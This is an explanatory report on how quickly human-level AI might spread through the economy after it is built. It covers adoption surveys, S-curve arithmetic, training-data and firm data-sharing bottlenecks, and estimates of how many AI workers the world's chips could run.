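# How Fast AI Would Spread After Reaching Human Level

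## From what AI can do to what it is used for

Human-level AI means artificial intelligence that can do most of the work people do with their minds, such as programming, bookkeeping, legal research and running a project. Forecasters disagree about when someone will build it and about how long it would then take to spread into actual use, a process economists call diffusion. Some expect diffusion to take years or decades, because AI needs training data for each job and many expensive chips, and because regulators and firms move slowly. Others expect AI to improve its own software first and then spread through the economy within months. A few expect a new kind of AI, so capable from the start that it has almost no period of deployment.

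### Four separate events

The capability to do bookkeeping exists once an AI company has, in its own data centre, a model that can keep a firm's books as well as a bookkeeper does. Then the company releases the model, so that outsiders can pay for it or download it. Then some bookkeepers and firms use it. Last, and perhaps much later, it does a large share of all bookkeeping. Years can pass between any two of these events, and a company may never release a model, for legal or commercial reasons. Use can also come before release, because a company can use its own model internally. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts a company's use of its own model as a form of deployment.

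*What will be left for us to work on?* instead divides the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND separate capability, deployment and the first measurable effects on society. They point out that computer scientists mostly forecast capability, while economists mostly forecast the effects. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

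Sarma and colleagues' other illustration is weaker. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute this 69-year gap to the need for economic deployment, but they also list it as an effect of the question's wording, so it would be a mistake to read it as an estimate of how long diffusion takes.

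### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI is now very capable, but its abilities are very uneven. In February, Bengio and colleagues described these capabilities as "jagged", reporting that AI had achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems while leading systems still struggled to count the objects in a picture or recover from small mistakes in a long piece of work.

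Even within one kind of work, what AI can do depends on how often it has to succeed. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents (models that plan and use tools with little supervision) could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The evaluation group METR, cited by Sarma and colleagues, estimated that one leading model of the same period would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Newer models have gone well past both marks, but their abilities are still uneven. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson writes that AI is still worse than people at learning a new skill from little data and at applying what it has learned to new situations.

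Companies sell very capable models to anyone with a credit card, so the gap that matters for now is between some people using AI and AI doing much of the work. The share of American workers who use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). But in the same national survey, people spent only 6.3% of all working hours using AI, and it saved them 2.2% (Nordqvist, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, 2026). Dividing 6.3 by 45 gives roughly a seventh of the working week for the average user. Europe looks similar. In a European Central Bank survey, 44% of employed people in the euro area used AI at least weekly, but only about 18% used it daily (Business Quarter, *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%*, 2026).

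Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, the working paper behind the American task figures, call this adoption "widespread but shallow". They showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they perform and which of those they use AI for. Two in five tasks had adoption rates above 20%, and none had a rate above 70%. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that 9% of workers account for more than half of the hours that AI saves.

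Estimates of AI adoption depend on what is counted. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) finds that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, compared with about 41% of workers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms had adopted it. But these executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. All of these figures describe tools that people still supervise, so they are only indirect evidence of how firms would adopt a system that could replace a whole employee.

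### The shape of adoption

New technologies tend to spread slowly, then fast, then slowly again, following an S-shaped curve. In a simple model that produces this curve, the share of firms using the technology, *s*, grows at the rate *k* × *s* × (1 − *s*), where *k* sets the pace. Growth is slow at first because few firms have adopted the technology for others to learn from, and it slows again at the end because few firms are left to persuade. It is fastest when half of firms have adopted.

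In a hypothetical case, one firm in a hundred uses a technology at the start, and the ratio of users to non-users triples each year.

| Year | Firms using it | Gain in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | |
| 1 | 3% | 2 points |
| 2 | 8% | 5 points |
| 3 | 21% | 13 points |
| 4 | 45% | 24 points |
| 5 | 71% | 26 points |
| 6 | 88% | 17 points |
| 7 | 96% | 8 points |
| 8 | 99% | 3 points |

On the curve, half of all firms have adopted after a little over four years, whereas a straight line drawn through the first year's gain would put that point at about 25 years. It is therefore hard to tell from early figures how fast adoption will be. The share of American working hours that generative AI saves rose from 1.6% in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.2% a year later, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, and either slow or fast adoption could begin that way. Adoption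 may also level off well short of 100%.

The share of workers who use AI at all is further along, but it is growing more slowly than adoption among the invented firms. It rose from 33% to 45% in 21 months, so the ratio of users to non-users grew by about a third a year. An S-curve through those two points would reach 70% of workers around the end of 2029. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and better AI could make it steeper. Existing users could also use AI more as they gain experience. Bick and colleagues find that experienced users turn to AI for more of their tasks, as if workers learn the tool once and then look for other places to apply it.

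### When the clock starts

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defines the diffusion gap as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives even odds that it lasts less than ten years. The gap starts before release, so it includes the time it takes to release the system, get it past regulators and fit it to particular uses. It ends when AI does the work, which is a much harder condition to meet than people using AI at work.

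Davidson starts from AI-human parity in AI research. A company reaches parity when its AIs alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers would without any AI developed after 2020. A system trained for research could pass this test and still be poor at selling insurance or auditing a hospital. Davidson expects such a system to speed up AI software progress inside the data centre first, and to learn the rest of the economy's jobs afterwards.

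Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a different kind of AI in mind, one that learns unfamiliar work unaided, as a person does, without a training project for each job. He doubts that today's language models will ever become that. So he would not yet start counting how long human-level AI takes to spread, and he might not start even if language models were in every office.

A hypothetical example shows how the choice of starting point affects forecasts. Suppose a company reaches AI-human parity in January 2030. In January 2032 its AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In January 2034 a new design learns any job unaided, and in January 2035 AI is doing half of all knowledge work. The wait for that last milestone is five years from Davidson's starting point, three from Alexander's and one from Byrnes's. Three forecasters who predicted all these dates correctly could give these three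 different numbers and appear to disagree.

We learn very little from a forecast such as "AI will take a year to spread" unless we know which events mark the start and end of that year. Forecasters still disagree on substance even when they measure between the same events. Byrnes, for example, expects a different order of events.

### How AI systems learn, and what it costs to run them

Davidson's and Byrnes's starting points both turn on how a machine picks up a skill, and four terms cover most of what follows.

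Imitation learning means training a system to reproduce what people wrote or did. Developers start by training a language model this way on an enormous quantity of human text, adjusting it until it is good at predicting what comes next. Later they may add demonstrations of a particular kind of work.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a rule or a judge scores the attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The task and its scoring rule together form a training environment. For a bookkeeping model, this could be a made-up company's ledger with an error in it, and a point for finding the error. The model doesn't need a human to show it how to do the task, so it can end up better than any human example. But somebody has to build the environment, and some work is hard to score.

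Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. People are good at this. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observes that a person can learn to do useful work with a remote-controlled robot after very little training. He takes this as a sign that robotics lacks a good enough learner more than it lacks hardware. Davidson gives an example from AI research. Today's models could not have learned to understand the transformer, the design they run on, from the original paper alone. They understand it because they trained on millions of posts, tutorials and pieces of code about it.

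Inference is running a trained model to do work. A company trains a model more or less once but pays for inference every time somebody uses the model. Each AI worker, meaning one running copy that does roughly the work of one person, occupies chips for as long as it works. Models that reason at length before they answer occupy more chips.

### Four delays, and how they add up

Even once a human-level model exists, four things can keep it from doing a job. The model may need data about that particular job. There may be too few chips to run enough AI workers for all the available work. Laws, regulators or privacy rules may forbid its use. And firms may have to reorganise by connecting systems, rewriting procedures and deciding who is responsible for mistakes.

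Survey data suggest that privacy rules may already be limiting the use of AI. Standard measures of how well AI suits an occupation predict that 61% of American medical secretaries would use it, but only 16.8% do. Equitable Growth's column links the shortfall to the sensitive records that people in such jobs handle.

The total delay depends on how many of the steps can happen at the same time. If, for illustration, data takes one year, chips two, permission three and reorganisation five, the total is eleven years when each step must wait for the previous one to finish, but only five when all four start together. The real delay would probably be somewhere in between. A regulator may want to examine a system that has already learned the job, and a cautious firm may reorganise only once the regulator has agreed, while chip factories keep building throughout. Data, permission and reorganisation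 would then take nine years in sequence, and the chips would add no extra time.

How much removing one delay speeds up diffusion depends on whether the delays run one after another or at the same time. Suppose a new method eliminates the data delay. If the delays run one after another, diffusion comes a year sooner. If they run at the same time, nothing changes, because firms are still reorganising. Cutting reorganisation from five years to one would help in that case, but the total would fall only to three years, because permission takes that long. Showing that one delay will vanish is therefore little help in forecasting the total, unless the forecaster also shows that it was the longest or that the others were waiting for it.

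Delays can also start before human-level AI arrives. If reorganising around AI takes a firm five years, and it has already spent four of them doing so with weaker systems, only one year remains when the human-level model arrives. The delays may also depend on what the AI can do, because a sufficiently capable system might help to deploy itself, as Sarma and colleagues note.

All four numbers also differ from job to job. A translation agency may need little more than enough chips, while a hospital may face every delay at once. AI could be doing half of all knowledge work, which would count as closing Alexander's gap, even though medicine and the courts had barely begun to use it.

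## Learning each job from human examples

A very capable AI model may still have learned almost nothing in training about a particular job, such as settling claims for a dental insurer. Somebody then has to collect examples of people settling claims, or build a training environment where the model can practise, and the next job requires the same effort. If AI can learn only this way, it will spread no faster than people can gather the data. In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025), David Hugh-Jones describes "a slow grind where different domains of expertise are conquered one by one". He distinguishes "cognitive AGI" (artificial general intelligence that reasons and learns as well as a person) from "economic AGI", which can do every job as well as a person. Cognitive AGI could exist for years before economic AGI.

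Most of this delay would come before Alexander's diffusion gap begins, but after Davidson's starting point of AI-human parity in AI research.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

In his Forethought essay, Davidson divides shortages of training data into shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. In a shortage of quantity, the AI company has too little of a kind of data it already holds, such as encyclopedia articles or programming tasks of a given difficulty. In a shortage of quality, its examples of the skill aren't good enough. It might have thousands of students' attempts at hard maths problems but very few careful expert solutions. In a shortage of coverage, the skill is missing from the data altogether. Davidson's examples are operating factory machines, and building a financial model in Excel when the company has only finished spreadsheets and no record of anyone making one.

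The dental insurer's problem is that the available data doesn't cover the work. A company can often get more or better data within its own data centre, by generating extra tasks or filtering out bad text. But to learn how claims adjusters decide doubtful cases, it probably has to get data from the adjusters.

### Patel's objection to training task by task

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel recounts a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model for it would be easy to train. Patel doesn't dispute this, but he objects that the model would fit one laboratory's way of preparing slides. He adds that the biologist's week is full of other small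 tasks that would each need their own data and training, whereas a human assistant picks such things up from a few words of correction.

Suppose the macrophage classifier costs $20,000 to build and saves the biologist two hours a week, worth $5,000 a year. It would pay for itself after four years, provided the laboratory didn't change its stains before then. If a thousand laboratories could use the same classifier, each one's share of the cost would be only $20, and building it would clearly be worthwhile. Whether training AI for a job makes financial sense therefore depends largely on how much of the job is specific to one workplace, which Patel thinks people underestimate.

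Patel also sees a contradiction in AI companies paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argues that this effort is wasted if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the practice to old "expert systems", programs built by writing specialists' rules as code. Today the specialists supply worked examples instead of rules.

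The effort is large. Palazzolo's *'Reinforcement Learning Gym' Startup, Buoyed by Labs' Appetite For Training Data* describes AI developers paying startups to copy popular applications such as Salesforce and Excel so that models can practise on them. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example answers and scoring guides. He points to advertisements for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files, a skill that human office workers learn without hundreds of teachers.

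But Patel concedes in the same essay that many white-collar tasks are common, so a company that trains a model on one of them can spread the cost over billions of uses. This is the thousand-laboratories case on a much larger scale. He now expects wasteful training to be profitable for predictable work. He still doubts that it can prepare a model for jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day, and he counts software engineering among them.

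When Patel raised the objection in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, replied that companies are not trying to cover every skill. He compared today's training environments to the text that developers used to train early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from text from across the internet and could do things that nobody had set out to teach it, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices in roughly the right proportion. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way once the environments are varied enough. A model might then learn most jobs after practising a fraction of them.

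We can't tell from the companies' spending who is right, because a company that hoped for generalisation would also buy a wide variety of environments. A better test would be whether each new job takes a model fewer examples than the last. Davidson, who is much more optimistic than Patel about where this leads, wrote in September 2026 that generalisation from reinforcement learning still seemed fairly limited, which favours Patel's view for now.

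AI might get around this problem without becoming a better learner. A reader commenting on Patel's December essay imagined thousands of AI agents working together like a company. They would notice when they lacked a skill, build environments to teach it and train on them. The agents might need a thousand times as much data as a person but still learn a job sooner, because so many copies would be collecting it. The commenter made an exception for war, because there aren't a thousand different wars for the copies to learn from.

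People still have to do much of that building. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which makes training environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer, for its article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that human expertise is the main constraint. His example is training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Designing the tasks takes skilled red-teamers, people who attack systems to find their weaknesses, and there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He warned that companies that try to go faster will "just produce slop".

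McIntyre's example, top red-teamers, comes from a very small profession. There are far more bookkeepers, and a firm that wants to automate bookkeeping doesn't need the world's best. His warning seems most relevant to specialised work such as rare surgery or chip factory design, where few people know the job and an error could do serious damage.

### The human-quality ceiling

AI companies have increasingly sought the best human data they can find. According to Forethought, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Mercor, a marketplace for expert contractors, had reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $2 billion by mid-2026. Davidson cautions that such revenue figures overstate what AI companies spend on experts, because they include the marketplaces' margins, less skilled work and sales to other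 customers.

This approach is limited by what Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling, which is the best data that a company can easily get from human experts and their work. A good undergraduate's worked solution is below the ceiling. While a company's data is below it, the company can improve that data by removing bad examples or hiring better experts. Above the ceiling, there are no better experts to hire, so the company has to create better data than any that exists. It could have a model think about a problem for far longer than usual, then train the next model on the result. It could also set tasks that no human can do, if it has a way to score the attempts. Davidson expects this to be harder than collecting human data, but possible.

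In mathematics, AI systems trained on human work have gone beyond the human level. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n* to the power 2.25 steps, and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), so there was no human demonstration to copy. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

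These results don't show that imitation alone can pass the ceiling, because developers also train their models by reinforcement learning. Mathematics suits that method unusually well because checking an answer is easier than finding one. As Transformer explains, an AI can produce many problems and answers, and the company can train on the ones that check out. A mathematician can also pose a problem she cannot solve and have a proof checker score the AI's attempts. Davidson notes in Forethought that a successful attempt at such a task is above the ceiling by definition, since no human could have supplied it.

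A checker also makes it worthwhile to try many times. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work. (A mathematician says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this.) Thousands of the agents' attempts could fail harmlessly, because the checker would reject them.

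Some ordinary work is nearly as easy to check as mathematics. An employer can see whether the accounts balance or a delivery has arrived. But a head teacher may not learn for years whether a new timetable was a good idea, and by then other changes will have affected the results too. A salesperson can't make the same pitch to the same client a thousand times and keep the best one. Amodei told Patel that his one small fundamental doubt concerns tasks like these that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He also said that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't, which would make mathematics more relevant to the head teacher's work than it seems.

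The spread of AI through the economy probably depends less on whether it can surpass the best humans than on how many jobs it can learn. An AI bookkeeper only has to be about as good as the person a firm would otherwise employ. The mathematical results came in a field with a vast written record and a reliable way to check answers, and the dental insurer may have neither.

### Three hundred years of experience

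Davidson argues in Forethought that collecting data about every job would not take long if the whole world cooperated. A thousand people in each job could record their screens and wear video cameras on their heads for four months. Together they would record about 333 working years of each job, which he rounds to 300. At 2,000 working hours a year, each person would record about 670 hours.

Davidson doesn't say how many jobs there are, but the US government's Standard Occupational Classification lists 867 detailed occupations. A thousand people in each would make 867,000 people, about half of one per cent of American workers, and they would record nearly 290,000 years of experience. This would still take only four months, because people in every occupation could record at the same time. A $10,000 bonus for each person would total $8.7 billion, which looks affordable for an industry that, according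 to Transformer, already spends billions of dollars a year on outside data. At the bankers' rate of $150 an hour, the total would be about $87 billion.

However, 867 is a low count of the jobs AI would have to learn. The classification has a single entry for lawyers, for example, whether they handle divorces or mergers. If each occupation contained 20 specialisms that AI had to learn separately, the project would need 17 million people, about a tenth of American workers, and the bonuses would come to $173 billion. Even 20 may be too few. Wyclif's Dust asks whether the unwritten skills of a town planner in Leeds would carry over to Bristol, or those of a trader to a hedge fund with a different approach. Davidson expects AI to learn skills specific to one role by shadowing the person who does it, as an apprentice would, and he accepts that this would be slower.

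If a person takes two years to learn a job, 300 years of recordings is enough for an AI that needs up to 150 times as much experience. Today's systems often need far more. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager learning to drive, even if the teenager's whole childhood counts as training. At those ratios, an AI learning the two-year job would need 6,000 to 60,000 people to record their work for four months. Across 867 occupations, the total would be 5 million to 52 million people. Davidson's estimate of a thousand people per job therefore assumes an AI that learns from much less data than today's systems. He expects self-improving AI to have developed such a learner before the recording starts.

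### What the recordings would miss

Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance, doubts that recordings would work so quickly. He gives the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. If every TSMC employee wore a camera, narrated the job aloud and answered the AI's questions when it got stuck, Reed told Transformer, you would need months of such data to begin with, the first round wouldn't work, and learning how to use this new kind of data would then take more time. He expects these small frictions to lengthen an AI takeoff by several years.

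The number of rounds could explain much of the gap between Davidson's estimate of months and Reed's of years. Suppose each round takes four months of recording and another four months to train a model, try it out and discover what is missing. One round then takes eight months, and three rounds take two years. If each round also requires new equipment or negotiations with the employer, a total of three or four years would not be surprising.

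There are good reasons to expect more than one round. A camera shows what a claims adjuster did but not what made her suspicious, which is presumably why Reed adds the narration. But people can't narrate everything they know. Wyclif's Dust uses Michael Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" for unwritten skill that shows only in practice. Recordings would capture more of this than text does because they show the practice, but an AI would still have to work out which of the many things on the screen the adjuster was responding to.

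Four months is also too short to capture some tasks. Accountants who record from May to August won't film the closing of the annual accounts, however many of them take part. The recordings also won't show how most large decisions turned out. Reed raises the extreme case of running a company successfully for decades, for which the data doesn't yet exist. And a recording shows only the option that the worker chose. To learn what would have happened otherwise, an AI has to try other options or use a simulation good enough to trust.

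Meta has already tried something like Davidson's plan on its own staff. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that the company's Model Capability Initiative captured American employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and occasional snapshots of their screens. In a memo, Meta's chief technology officer described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work". Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that an internal announcement described models as excellent at research and coding but still lacking basic computer habits, such as choosing from dropdown menus. This gap is a fairly good illustration of Patel's complaint.

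Meta announced the programme in April 2026 and at first gave employees no way to opt out. More than 1,800 of them signed a petition against it, worried about exposing passwords and immigration documents, and in some cases about training their own replacements. In June, Meta let them pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered that the recordings, including private conversations, were accessible across the company, and Meta suspended the programme. It has not explained how it used the data. Meta had no outside firm to persuade, because it owned the computers, employed the workers and wanted the data for its own models, but it still had to stop within months. Recording people in 867 occupations would mean dealing with similar problems at thousands of employers.

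### Firms that keep their data

Davidson thinks the bigger uncertainty is whether firms would share their data at all. A firm's knowledge of its customers and methods may be its only protection from competitors. If it gives that knowledge to an AI company, its competitors can use the resulting AI. Davidson writes in Forethought that firms normally refuse today, and that AI companies win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

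One of his replies is that an AI company could offer a firm more than all the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in the AI company's shares, and still make money. A model trained on many firms' data could create far more value across the economy than any one of those firms could capture alone.

That might fail because chief executives like running their companies, or because each firm hopes to be the last to sell. In the version of the essay with footnotes, Forethought gives an invented example of three sandwich companies, Bread, Butter and Cheese, which each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the company that held out now controls the scarce ingredient and takes $4. The two sellers share the remaining $1, down from $2 before, so no pair wants to go first. A deal among all three is also unstable,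 because at least one company would get $3 or less of the $9 and could get $4 by holding out. All three would gain by agreeing to sell together and split the money, but somebody has to organise that. Davidson isn't sure how realistic the example is.

He puts more weight on his other reply, an exclusive deal in which the AI company trains a copy of its model on one firm's data and that copy works only for that firm. The firm keeps its secrets, which are now in a model as well as in its employees' heads. This seems much easier to sell to a chief executive, but it gives up the pooling that made the 300 years possible. An insurer with five claims adjusters would collect 20 months of experience in four months. To learn the job from that, a model would have to learn about as quickly as a person, unless it had already learned most of the work elsewhere.

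Exclusive deals could also fail because firms don't trust the AI company to keep its word, or because employees resist, as Meta's did. Davidson doubts that the law would be a strong barrier, because firms already share sensitive data with cloud providers and the training could happen on their own systems. He expects real delays in heavily regulated industries, however. Finally, he argues that once one firm in an industry has an AI workforce, its rivals will find it very hard to compete without one.

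A market in company data exists in 2026, and many of the known sellers have shut down. Failed startups sell their Slack archives, emails and code through intermediaries, and other companies turn the material into simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise, according to Futurism's *Whale Fall*. One defunct company, cielo24, received "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for its records (beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, quoting Forbes). A defunct company has no business left to protect, so these sales are only weak evidence that an operating company would sell. Brokers are now approaching companies with offers, and the pitches WIRED reviewed included one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). These fees are small for a large firm and far below the value of its future profits.

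The biggest known sale is of data from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. In August, Google won the bankruptcy auction for the airline's emails, chats and documents (Bomey (2026), in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*). The price was $10 million for about 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages, or less than two cents a message. The flight attendants' union objected, and 121 federal lawmakers criticised the sale. A judge approved it in November, after Google had agreed to strip out names and leave out some records, including medical, safety and disciplinary ones (Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*). The safety records might have been especially useful for training an AI to run an airline.

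So even with a willing seller, approval took about three months after the auction, and the buyer didn't get all of the data. Such purchases may get harder, since lawmakers in Washington state are pushing a bill that would stop employers from selling workers' data for AI training, even with the names removed (Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*). Competition can push a reluctant firm to share its data. That pressure would be much weaker if a law also stopped the firm's local rivals from selling, though companies in other states could still sell.

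## How many AI workers the world's chips could run

Software costs almost nothing to copy, but each copy of an AI needs chips to run. A million AI bookkeepers could start work the day after the first one only if there were enough chips to run them all. If the world's chips can run only five million AI workers, AI can do only about five million people's work, however good it is.

### Why large models run in data centres

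A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters. It produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, about three-quarters of a word on average. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, with every parameter in use. Many models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any one token, but the rest must stay in memory because the model may use them for the next token.

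A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token. Nvidia's H100, the AI chip researchers use as a unit for counting others, can do about 10^15 operations a second, enough in principle for 5,000 tokens.

Getting the parameters to the processor is harder. If each parameter takes up one byte and all of them are active, the chip has to read 100 gigabytes for every token. A laptop whose memory supplied 100 gigabytes a second would produce one token a second. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025) lists the H100's memory at about 3.6 terabytes a second, with room for 90 gigabytes. Two H100s could each hold half of the model and read that half 72 times a second.

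But two chips producing 72 tokens a second can do enough arithmetic to produce 10,000. Companies recover some of the difference by serving many users at once, since the chips can read the parameters once and produce a token for each user. This requires closely connected chips and a steady stream of users, both of which a data centre has.

### A formula for AI workers

These quantities give a rough estimate of how many AI workers a stock of chips can run:

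workers = (chips × operations per second × utilisation) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per worker)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' arithmetic that does useful work. The first bracket is the number of operations available per second, and the second bracket is the number that one worker needs.

At 10% utilisation, 10 million chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second would supply 10^21 useful operations a second. If the model has 100 billion active parameters and a worker needs 10 tokens a second, each worker takes 2 × 10^12 operations a second. The chips could therefore run 500 million workers, or 50 per chip.

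The AI workforce would be enormous. For comparison, the United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, according to *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the blog of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. AI workers could work all night, so the essay suggests counting each one as three people on eight-hour shifts.

Ten tokens a second is 450 words a minute, compared with 52 for a person typing and 238 for a person reading in the essay's figures. But AI models often use more words than people do for the same work, because they may reason at length before answering, try several approaches and reread the same documents. If a model needs a hundred times as many tokens, or 1,000 a second, the same chips can run only 5 million workers, each using two chips.

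### How memory lowers the estimates

The 10% utilisation partly accounts for slow memory, but the amount of memory also limits how many workers can share a chip. While a model works, it stores intermediate results for everything it has read and written so far, called the KV cache, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. Each worker needs its own cache, which grows as the task gets longer.

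Suppose one worker's notes take up 10 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 720 gigabytes of memory, and the model takes up 100. That leaves room for 62 workers, or fewer than eight per chip instead of 50, which cuts the total from 500 million workers to about 78 million. A company could have more workers than it runs at any one moment by moving the notes of idle workers to cheaper memory.

For workers that need 1,000 tokens a second, the limit is how fast the chips can read their memory. When that memory is full, the eight chips take 25 milliseconds to read the parameters and the notes for all 62 streams of text. Each read adds one token to each stream, so each stream advances by 40 tokens a second. Ten million chips would produce about 3.1 billion tokens a second, enough for 3.1 million workers instead of 5 million.

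| Tokens per second per worker | Workers, from arithmetic alone | Workers, with memory limits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 million | 78 million |
| 1,000 | 5 million | 3 million |

However, each worker would have to combine 25 streams to reach 1,000 tokens a second, because no single stream would run that fast. This would work for trying 25 approaches to a problem at once. But when each step of the reasoning depends on the last, only one stream can make progress, and the AI would take 25 times as long as the person it replaced.

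All of these estimates depend heavily on the model. A model with ten times as many active parameters would cut both figures based on arithmetic alone to a tenth.

### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. In a supplement from April 2025, Dean projected that by the end of 2027 the leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. The copies would use 6% of the company's computing power, mostly in chips specialised for inference. If speed counts as extra workers, they would equal about 50 million people working at human speed. The supplement's detailed projection is lower, with 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second. If a person thinks at 10 tokens a second, those copies would do the work of about 26 million people.

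Dean's calculations also show how much total output a company gives up to make each worker faster. He imagines a thousand inference chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory, running a model of 10 trillion parameters. With one copy of the model on each chip and as many workers as the memory can hold, they run 440,000 workers at 45 tokens a second. If the company spreads each copy over ten chips and gives it only ten workers, it gets 1,000 workers at 1,350 tokens a second. Each worker is 30 times as fast, but total output falls by a factor of about 15. A company might accept this for urgent research, but it would make no sense for a backlog of insurance claims.

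So far, the supply of chips has kept up with the forecast. Dean assumed the leading company would average one million H100-equivalents during 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, which is consistent with that average.

Dean projected that the world would have 18 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 and 40 million by the end of 2026. Epoch's database of chip sales showed more than 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives 21.3 million for the last quarter of 2025.

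The world's stock of AI chips has also grown faster than the 2.25-fold a year Dean assumed. It has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. Another year of 3.3-fold growth would put it at roughly 50 to 70 million H100 equivalents today. These counts suit training better than inference, because Epoch AI converts chips into H100 equivalents by arithmetic speed and leaves out differences in memory.

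Dean's assumptions about how the company would use its chips are harder to accept. He assumes the best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while improving from the level of a typical researcher to far beyond any human. If it stayed at 10 trillion, the formula would give a fifth as many copies. His 600,000 copies would also use about half of the chips' arithmetic capacity, five times the utilisation in the example above, even with each number stored in only eight bits.

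The forecast also relies on inference chips that did not exist when it was written. Chips built only for inference were still a niche product in 2026. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) reports that Groq's chips are used where responses must be very fast and Cerebras's are used in systems built from wafer-sized chips, while Nvidia keeps the general market.

Dean's figures for Cerebras help explain this. Its chip reads its memory 5,800 times as fast as an H100, but it holds only 44 gigabytes and costs $2 million to $3 million, compared with $40,000 for an H100. For the same money, a buyer gets about 90 times the reading speed and less than a hundredth of the memory. Such chips could help a lot with long chains of reasoning, where a worker has to wait for each token. They do little for a company that wants as many ordinary workers as possible, because they don't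 have enough memory to hold all the workers' notes.

### One company's chips or the whole planet's

The company that first builds human-level AI will own or rent only some of the world's chips. *Counting AGIs* therefore estimates the first population of AI workers from the chips that trained the model. Davidson had earlier made this kind of estimate for GPT-4. If its training took 3 × 10^25 operations over 115 days, the chips performed about 3 × 10^18 operations a second. At 10^12 operations per token, the same chips could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 workers at 10 tokens a second each.

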